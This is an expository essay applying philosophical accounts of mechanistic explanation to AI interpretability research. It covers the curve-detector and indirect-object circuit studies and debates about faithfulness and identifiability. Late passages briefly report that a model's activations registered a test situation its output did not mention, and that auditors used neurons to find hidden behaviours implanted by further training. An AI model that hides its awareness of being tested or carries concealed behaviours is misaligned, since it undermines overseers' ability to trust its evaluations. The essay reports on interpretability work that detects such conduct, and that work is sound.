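# Philosophical accounts of mechanistic explanation applied to AI interpretability

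## What counts as a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the parts of the system behind it, what those parts do and how they fit together. Physiologists explain circulation this way when they describe the heart's chambers and valves. Since about 2000, philosophers of science known as the new mechanists have worked out what such explanations require, mostly from cases in biology and neuroscience. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, similarly try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Some of them now use the new mechanists' work to judge claims about neural networks, as do philosophers, including Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook in a 2024 paper.

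The new mechanists were reacting to an older view that explaining something means deriving it from a law of nature. That view has a well-known problem with the direction of explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) covers. One can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow as easily as the reverse, yet only the height explains the shadow. The law-based view also fits biology badly. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the example of cellular respiration, where a fixed ratio limits how much ATP (the molecule in which cells store energy) a cell can make from the oxygen it consumes. Citing the ratio describes what happens but doesn't explain why. When they searched for journal articles with "mechanism" and "protein synthesis" in the title, they found 302, but they found none with "law" and "protein synthesis".

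### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to an end state. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding, pushing or opening. The definition includes activities separately because a list of parts and their properties does not show how anything changes. For example, explaining how penicillin clears up pneumonia requires describing what the penicillin does.

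Their main example is depolarisation, the rise in voltage inside a nerve cell as sodium ions flow in. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The cell's membrane contains sodium channels, proteins that can open a pore for sodium ions. Each channel has a corkscrew-shaped stretch with evenly spaced positive charges along it. When a signal spreading down the cell makes the inside less negative, the change repels those charges and the corkscrew turns, which opens the pore. Hairpin-shaped sections of the protein then move into the opening, and their pattern of charges makes the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in, and the voltage rises to a peak of roughly +50 millivolts.

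The phenomenon is the rise in voltage. The parts are the membrane, the channels with their sub-parts, and the ions, and the activities are repelling, turning, opening and diffusing. Organisation is the arrangement and timing that the result depends on. The channel has to span the membrane, the charges have to be where the incoming signal can repel them, and the turning has to happen before the ions flow. Machamer and colleagues see a gap in the explanation if nobody can say how one stage produces the next, even when every part has been identified.

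Bechtel and Abrahamsen proposed a similar definition in 2005, in which a mechanism is "a structure performing a function" by means of its parts, their operations and how these are organised. They worried that describing mechanisms as having a start and a finish favours linear processes, when a mechanism inside a larger one, such as the heart in the circulatory system, responds continuously to its surroundings. They also distinguished the mechanism, which operates in nature whether or not anyone knows about it, from the explanation, which people give using a model of the mechanism that can be wrong.

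Many philosophers have since adopted a less demanding definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition omits regularity, to include mechanisms that work only once, and also omits function. Such a mechanism can be random, contain feedback loops and have parts scattered through a system. A jigsaw puzzle does not qualify because its pieces do nothing, and neither does a mere correlation.

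A component of a mechanism can also be a mechanism itself. The opening of sodium channels is a component of depolarisation, which is a component of chemical signalling between neurons, which is a component of most larger-scale mechanisms in the brain. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) identifies the same structure in the leading theory of how animals remember places, which links molecules, cells, brain regions and whole organisms. In this literature, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of it. Size does not determine level. A sodium channel in a neuron is much smaller than a heart valve, but neither is part of the other, so there is no answer to which is at the lower level. Researchers stop breaking a mechanism down when they reach parts and activities that their field considers unproblematic.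 In 1999, neurobiologists usually stopped at molecules and ions, and rarely went down to quantum physics.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

A neuron has many parts besides sodium channels, and most of them play no role in the rise in voltage. The new mechanists call a part "constitutively relevant" to a phenomenon when it belongs to the mechanism for that phenomenon. The best-known test for constitutive relevance comes from Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* and builds on an idea about causes from the philosopher James Woodward.

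Interventionism holds that causes are what one could intervene on to change their effects. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by moving the needle. The intervention must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of patients who take a useless drug and recover because being given a pill cheers them up. Giving them the pill fails the requirement because it affects recovery through their mood and not through the drug. The intervention need not be humanly possible, so the moon can cause the tides although nobody can move it. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) bases explanation on the same idea. To explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed under certain changes, using generalisations that still hold when those changes occur.

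Craver's test for whether a physical part of a system belongs to a mechanism, mutual manipulability, works in two directions. The part belongs if changing its activity changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes its activity. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* applies both halves of the test to sodium channels, with the action potential (the brief electrical spike that a neuron fires) as the phenomenon. Working from the bottom up, an experimenter inactivates the channels with a drug and observes the effect on the rising phase of the spike. Working from the top down, the experimenter injects current to make the cell fire and observes the channels' conductance change. The cell's DNA, by contrast, is physically part of the cell but does not generate or shape the spike.

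It is less clear what follows when only one half of the test succeeds. Blood flow in the brain rises while a person performs a mental task, but preventing the rise does not prevent the performance. Craver's book therefore excludes blood flow from the mechanism. But in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich hold that success in both directions shows relevance, failure in both shows irrelevance, and a mixed result leaves the question open. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the book needs the stronger reading, on which a mixed result can show irrelevance, because otherwise the test could not separate good explanations from bad ones in the way Craver wanted.

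A deeper objection concerns the top-down half. A clean intervention on the whole would have to affect the part only through the whole. This is impossible because the whole is made up of its parts, so any change to the whole is already a change to some of them.

Craver and colleagues answered by redescribing the experiments. They treat the phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, and the component as something that lies causally between them. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Three experiments bear on whether a given touch-sensitive neuron belongs to the mechanism:

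- silence the neuron, tap the head, and see whether the worm fails to reverse;
- stimulate the neuron without a tap, and see whether the worm reverses;
- tap the head, and record whether the neuron fires as the worm reverses.

None of these requires a whole to act on its own part. The revised test adds the condition that the experiments must concern the same activity. A neuron might fire in oscillating bursts after a real tap, while the experimenter stimulates it with a steady 80 pulses a second. Calling both "activation" would hide this difference.

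This version gives only a sufficient condition, because mechanisms can have redundant parts. If one kidney is removed, the other compensates and the body still regulates the concentration of the blood, yet both kidneys belonged to the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini object that the repair turns constitutive explanation into ordinary causal explanation of what happens between input and output, and that it doesn't determine what lies outside the mechanism. Despite this dispute, biologists still combine interventions on parts with recordings during the whole behaviour, though philosophers disagree about exactly what the combination proves.

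### Sketches, possible mechanisms and actual ones

Knowing which parts matter is still some way from having the explanation. Craver distinguishes two ways in which a model can fall short, and the history of the action potential illustrates both. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre:

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

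The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and the remaining ions. Each of these three is a maximum conductance (G) multiplied by the difference between the voltage V and the value at which that current would stop. The quantities n, m and h, which vary with voltage and time, set how much of the potassium and sodium conductance is available. The equation reproduces the shape, threshold and speed of the spike, and it helped win its inventors a Nobel Prize.

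Hodgkin and Huxley denied that their equations explained how the membrane changes its permeability. They pictured sodium passing only when three particles are in place and a fourth is out of the way, with m³h as the probability of that arrangement. But they had chosen the powers and the number of variables to fit their curves, and wrote that quite different equations would probably have predicted the data equally well. In Craver's terms, the particles were a how-possibly account, a conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. A how-actually account describes the parts and activities that do produce it. Accurate prediction isn't enough to show that an account is how-actually. A slide rule, for example, gives correct products, but most people don't multiply the way it does.

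A sketch is an incomplete account, with black boxes where some parts or activities should be. Craver is most critical of sketches whose gaps are hidden by what he calls filler terms. These are words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" that name a job without saying how anything does it. They are harmless as placeholders, but give an illusion of understanding once people forget that they are placeholders. "Channel" was once such a word. At meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask speakers who used it to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

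The term "ion channel" gained its meaning gradually, as biochemists isolated and sequenced the channel proteins and physiologists recorded from single channels and altered them by mutation. Craver draws on this history for criteria that distinguish real parts from useful fictions. A real part should be detectable by several independent methods, have a stable cluster of properties, be something experimenters can use to change other things, and exist under the conditions that the explanation is about. Completeness and accuracy have to be checked separately, because a sketch can be accurate despite its gaps and a detailed model can be false throughout.

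### The vocabulary of interpretability

Biologists know every neuron in *C. elegans* and how the neurons connect, but they still needed experiments to learn how the worm backs up. A trained neural network is a purer example of a similar problem. Anyone with the file of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can repeat each step of the computation exactly. But the file does not show the learned organisation, meaning which weights work together and on what task.

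Researchers describe that organisation in terms of features and circuits. "Feature" can mean a property of the input that a network encodes, such as "this text is in French", or the network's pattern of activity that encodes it, and writers do not always make clear which they mean. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give an example from language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Given "ABABA", a model can predict "B" using induction heads. These are attention heads, components that draw on information from earlier positions in the text. They search for a previous "A" and work with other heads that attend to whatever followed it.

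Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the model's components. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting the output of one of these heads to zero, and check whether the model still predicts "B". In activation patching, they replace a component's output with its output on another input. For example, they can run the model on "ABABA" but replace a head's output with the one from a run on "ACACA". If the prediction shifts from "B" towards "C", the head carries information about which letter comes next.

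Individual neurons are often poor units for mechanistic explanation because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One attempt at a remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations (the values its components produce on a given input) as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. One item might be active mainly on Arabic script and another on legal prose. At first, such an item is only a correlate of legal prose, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that establishing more takes resource-intensive causal experiments.

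### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of articles that began in 2020. He wanted to set the study of circuits apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. The phrase has since spread well beyond that purpose, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses:

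- research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms;
- any research that describes a network's internals, including its weights or activations;
- any work by the community that grew up around the term, which has close ties to AI safety;
- the whole field of AI interpretability.

Only the causal use of "mechanistic" matches what the new mechanists mean. Two other uses classify work by the community or field it belongs to. Another covers any description of a network's internals, but such a description may only list parts or note that some activation rises with some kind of input, and new mechanists don't count either as an explanation on its own. The causal use requires intervening on what happens between input and output, and an ablation has the same form as blocking a neuron's sodium channel to see what happens to the spike. The match is more in substance than in origin, since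 Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the causal use to the theory of causal models, in which a mechanism is a function that turns some variables into others.

Some researchers want to narrow the term further, to accounts that trace a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. The induction-head account would then fall short, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern or how it gets from attending to the earlier letters to predicting "B". In Craver's terms, the account is a sketch, though experiments support the part it fills in.

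## A philosophical reading of the curve-detector research

The best-known attempt to apply the new mechanists' account to neural networks concerns artificial neurons that detect curves. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) use this case to argue that researchers should study trained networks the way life scientists study organisms.

### The argument for studying whole networks

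Kästner and Crook start from explainable AI, the wider field of methods for explaining what AI systems do. Researchers usually pick a method to suit the situation. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around a single classification to show which input features mattered most. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have led to a different decision, so a rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough. Both are useful, but neither shows how the network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs. Using many such methods doesn't solve the problem, because each captures one kind of information and the results stay unconnected. An EEG, similarly, measures electrical potentials in the brain but can't reveal the brain's structure.

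Kästner and Crook then turn to safety. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to understand what those systems can and cannot do. Testing alone can't provide this understanding, since there are far too many possible inputs to try. Anticipating a network's behaviour on untested inputs therefore requires finding out how its components work together. Biologists already have strategies for learning this about systems they did not design. Engineers design a network's architecture, but its internal organisation comes from training, so Kästner and Crook expect the same strategies to work on neural networks.

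Their example of the danger is CLIP, a model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. A method that highlights the important parts of the image would point to the label, but would not explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other cases. A weapons scanner at an airport could have the same weakness, and a mistake there could harm people.

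The example is a stronger argument for looking inside a network than for explaining all of it. Knowing about one kind of neuron was enough to make sense of the mistake, without an account of how the rest of CLIP works.

### How researchers found the curve circuit

The main case is a study of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published the study in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. InceptionV1's early layers consist of small filters that slide across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by learned weights and adds the results. The first filters work on pixels and can detect edges. Later filters work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they can detect more complicated shapes. The researchers treat each filter as one neuron.

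Kästner and Crook describe the research in terms of three activities that new mechanists had identified in the life sciences. Decomposition splits a phenomenon into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from its parts.

The *Distill* researchers began with feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families by what these images showed, such as edges, colour contrasts, lines or curves. This is mainly localisation, since it identifies where in the network each job is done. The fifth layer, 3b, contains ten curve detectors that respond most strongly to curves at different orientations. As a curve rotates, one detector's activity falls while another's rises.

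The researchers then decomposed curve detection into stages by tracing the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. Neurons that detect edges at particular angles feed into neurons that detect rough lines. Those feed into detectors for lines and for early, cruder curves, which combine into the final curve detectors. Much of the wiring repeats the same pattern at different angles, so anyone who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

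Tracing of this kind can be exact. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, use the fact that a curve detector's activity, before a final step that sets negative values to zero, is a weighted sum of the activities in the layer before:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is the activity of an earlier neuron, each w is the weight of its connection, and b is a constant. A neuron's contribution to the total is therefore its activity multiplied by its weight. The researchers turned these contributions into images to see which parts of a photograph had made a curve detector fire.

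Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the ten neurons showed clocks, so it may have detected clocks, or some limited set of curved objects, rather than curves in general. Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. Those that activated it strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve. Weak activations were much more common, though, and many came from photographs in which he had noticed no curve. Photographs with curves or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's average activity. The contribution images revealed faint curves in many of the others, and the researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise.

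Drawings gave cleaner evidence. The researchers drew bare curves with different orientations and radii, and the best of these raised a detector's activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The detectors also tolerated a wide range of radii, so they might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. To check, the researchers drew angles and gradually rounded them off, and the detectors responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder. Kästner and Crook cite the work with drawings as an example of the scientific norm that researchers should rule out alternative explanations before they trust a pattern.

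### Rebuilding the circuit

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the last step, recomposition. The researchers built an artificial version of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, following the algorithm they believed InceptionV1 had learned. They then showed drawn curves to both networks, and the hand-made detectors responded approximately as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations.

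Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, a term from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have done worse if it were false. Here, someone who was wrong about how edges, lines and early curves combine would be unlikely to pick weights by hand that reproduce the original responses. Training a second network to match the outputs would have been a much weaker test, because training might have succeeded whether or not the researchers understood the circuit. Hodgkin and Huxley's fitted equations were weak evidence about the cell membrane for a similar reason.

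How severe the test is depends on the alternative it is meant to rule out. The test is strong evidence that the researchers knew a way to detect curves with this kind of circuit, but weaker evidence against the possibility that InceptionV1 is organised differently and gives the same responses. Only the traced connections tie the algorithm to InceptionV1, and later experiments have shown that several explanations can fit the same network. The comparison also used simple drawings, and the hand-made circuit does not handle colours and textures as the original does.

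The account of the original neurons has gaps too. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can shift a neuron's activity by several standard deviations, which the short description of the algorithm gives no reason to expect. The ten detectors also cover some orientations poorly. The researchers knew of other neurons that partly make up for this, each responding to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes further curve detectors, found with sparse autoencoders, that are not apparent from single neurons. In Craver's terms, the 2021 account was a sketch, even if the parts it described were real.

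### What one success can support

Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, say InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons. The curve study explains ten of them, along with the earlier neurons they depend on. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Kästner and Crook want explanations that capture the entire functional structure of a model. They present the curve circuit as a proof of principle, but it spans only five early layers of one image classifier, which is a long way from that goal.

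The *Distill* researchers finished their work before Kästner and Crook analysed it, so the case shows that the philosophical account fits a success, but not that the account helped to produce one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) had already taken neuroscience and cell biology as models, and the team borrowed the idea of recurring circuit motifs directly from systems biology. The case is therefore some evidence that strategies from the life sciences work on neural networks. But one success cannot show how often they work. That would require comparing it with projects that split up a network's behaviour in the same way and failed.

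The philosophical reading helps in judging what each piece of evidence establishes. Sorting neurons into families produces only a list of parts, which new mechanists would not accept as an explanation. Tracing the connections between neurons shows how those parts are organised, and rebuilding the circuit tests whether the parts and their organisation are together enough to produce the phenomenon.

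Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, makes a parallel argument that also draws on Anthropic's research on language models. He applies Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism to image classification, where the arrival of an image is part of the set-up and a list of category probabilities is the end state. Recomposition is optional in his version. He notes that it is unclear how a neuron in a computer program can be a part in the mechanists' sense. He assumes that such neurons are abstractions of physical hardware components, but leaves a fuller defence of this assumption for elsewhere.

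### Doubts about feasibility

Kästner and Crook reply to six objections, four of which concern whether anyone could explain a large network mechanistically. The most obvious objection is that such a network has too many parameters to inspect one at a time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers look for patterns, which may each involve many parameters and recur throughout the network. Software can do some of the searching, and a useful explanation need not cover every parameter.

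A network might also rely on features that people have no concepts for. Kästner and Crook accept that this would make the work harder, but point out that scientists often have to invent concepts. They answer the complaint that biologists still can't explain the brain after decades of effort by arguing that networks are much easier to study. Researchers know a network's architecture, training data and weights, can perform almost any experiment on it precisely, and can build networks that are easier to understand.

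The remaining doubt about feasibility is that a network may not divide into parts with different functions at all. Kästner and Crook allow a part to be a pattern distributed across many neurons, and they treat how far a network decomposes as a question that only research can settle.

Recent results favour their optimism. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that he and many other researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units have one main job and only 2–4% remain mysterious. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges,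 Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that language models' neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Sparse autoencoders also found extra curve detectors in the original InceptionV1, which suggests that studying single neurons can miss some of a network's features. But if he is right, size and resistance to decomposition are weaker objections than they seemed in 2024, and researchers may be able to go well beyond five layers. They would still have to show how the labelled neurons work together.

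### Whether the knowledge pays off

The other two objections concern the value of the research, even if it succeeds. One is that developers produce new models faster than researchers can explain them. Kästner and Crook answer that the effort may be worthwhile where the stakes are high, and that findings about one model may transfer to similar ones. They even see an advantage in slowness, because requiring some mechanistic explanation before deployment would give political institutions time to react. The other is that knowing a model's internals won't let researchers predict its effects in society. Kästner and Crook concede that precise prediction is out of reach, but expect mechanistic knowledge to generalise to new settings better than the alternatives and to help people correct a model after its release.

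Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability has not produced the benefits expected of it. They regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the unusual cases in which safety problems often arise. They also cite disappointing results. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

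The curve circuit partly supports their point about compression. A few sentences capture the main algorithm, but they don't predict the neurons' sensitivity to tiny changes, and the hand-made version of the circuit lost the original's ability to handle colours and textures. For a safety case, those omissions could matter more than the algorithm.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. But the new mechanists never required explanations to start from the smallest parts. A heart valve can be a component of a mechanism, and a widespread pattern of activity might be one too. Kästner and Crook had already counted representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability for this reason. Their position removes much of the disagreement over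 levels, though a successful intervention does not always provide an explanation. If strengthening a pattern makes a model more honest, researchers have shown that the pattern affects honesty, but they still have to show what produces the pattern and how it acts on the model's answers.

Leading laboratories have since moved away from complete explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which is close to what Kästner and Crook ask for. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.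 A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and the need for interpretability has become more urgent. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss signs of trouble.

One tool that fits the new priorities translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. Such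 a description gives the content of an internal state but does not show how the network's parts produced the state or what they do with it. The audit therefore supports the claim that looking inside a model helps with safety, but counts against the stronger claim that safety requires an explanation of the whole system.

Individual neurons have had more mixed results as safety tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours that a model had acquired through further training. To do this, the auditors had to know which neurons had changed and what those neurons did, but they did not need a map of the whole network.

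## Experiments that test the standards

Rebuilding the curve circuit by hand tested whether its parts were enough to detect curves. The new mechanists require more than this from an explanation. It must show that each part is relevant, and describe what each part does and how the parts are organised. It must also describe how the system actually works. Later experiments bear on both requirements. The most instructive case for the first is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

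### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

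| Group | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Use the signal to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
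| Negative name movers | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name movers | Take over if researchers disable the name movers |

The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the score the model gives "Mary" as the next word minus the score it gives "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. To find the heads, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. Like activation patching, path patching replaces a head's output with its output on another input, here a sentence with three unrelated names. But it changes only what a chosen destination receives from that head, so the researchers can tell which heads act directly on which.

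### From information to organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims that are easy to confuse: that a component contains some information, that the network uses it, that the component has a particular role in the computation, and that several roles fit together in a particular organisation. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. For example, language models can encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they learned.

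The indirect-object research provides good evidence about which information the model uses. The heads that detect the repeated name might pass on the name itself or its position. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones that signalled a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, it fell by less than 8% of that drop. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John".

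The role of the name movers is also well supported. Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the induction heads' role is weaker. Earlier research had found that these heads help continue repeated patterns like "ABABA". Here they supply a position instead, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how.

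Path patching provides evidence of organisation, and so does a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

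The account also has a large gap, which makes it a sketch in Craver's terms. GPT-2 small's other main components are its MLP layers, which process each word position separately. The model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is disabled, but the account doesn't explain what these layers contribute.

Craver's mutual manipulability test can be illustrated with experiments by Wang and colleagues, who did not apply the test themselves. The bottom-up half succeeds because the logit difference dropped sharply when they patched the name movers' direct path to the output. The top-down half succeeds because the name movers direct an average of 59% of their attention to "Mary" when the model is given a sentence that calls for the behaviour.

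However, when the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads had taken over. In his book, Craver excluded blood flow from the mechanism for mental tasks, and the same reasoning would nearly exclude the heads that normally do most to produce the answer. This case favours the later view of Craver and his co-authors that a mixed result leaves open whether a part belongs to the mechanism. The backup heads resemble the second kidney in their example.

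### How the method affects the result

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They disabled every head outside it by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of its faithfulness. Yet a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, with a gap in logit difference of 0.1 instead of 0.46. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes every relevant part.

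For this reason they added a test of completeness. If C is the circuit, M the full model and F the average logit difference, then for any set K of components in the circuit this quantity should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The circuit did well when K was a random set or a single group of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even with backup heads included, the circuit was missing something that the model can use when heads are removed.

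Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it. The circuit specifies connections between heads, so disabling the other connections tests it more directly than disabling whole heads. Under that test, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when the researchers replaced outputs with those from one other sentence instead of with an average. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

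Some of this sensitivity is harmless. Mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next, so it tests how the model chooses between names. Setting the outputs to zero removes that shared information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit is undefined until researchers specify the ablation. New mechanists can accept this, since they hold that a mechanism is always the mechanism for a particular phenomenon. The variation between sentences is more damaging. A circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can match the model on average without explaining what the model does on either group.

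The choice of sentences and scoring also matters. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the right name scored higher than the other one in 99.3% of sentences. An account of how the model succeeds would not by itself explain these failures.

More precise interventions bring a different risk. Researchers sometimes try to change a single feature by patching only one direction in a component's activity, meaning one particular combination of its values. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that the result can be an illusion, including on the indirect-object task, because the patch can produce the expected change in output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Craver and his co-authors had anticipated this kind of mistake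 when they required experiments on a part, such as the worm's touch-sensitive neuron, to concern the same activity.

Compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. Later components partly made up for the loss, but the amount varied greatly between inputs, and sometimes they overcorrected. The effect of ablating a head therefore combines what the head normally does with how the rest of the model reacts to its absence.

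Hu and colleagues describe a case from biology in which the reaction to an intervention instead exaggerates a part's importance. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops them singing properly, but finches with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, which makes the region look more important for singing than it is. To establish a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting in advance which intermediate quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. The experiments on position and name came close to this, unlike a single score for the whole circuit.

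### Many explanations for one network

Even if a circuit passed all these tests, competing explanations might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained networks small enough that they could list a large share of the candidate explanations. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons, and learned logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

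They tried both of the field's main strategies. One starts with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its neurons. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that act like its variables. To check whether a group of neurons matches a variable, researchers replace the neurons' activity with the same neurons' activity on another input, and make the corresponding change to the variable. If the two match, the network's output should change in the same way as the algorithm's.

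For one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, neither strategy gave a unique answer:

- 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly.
- Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.
- Both of the algorithms they tried passed every replacement test. One computes "A or B, but not both", and the other "A without B, or B without A".
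- The algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways in total, because the same algorithm could match different groups of neurons.

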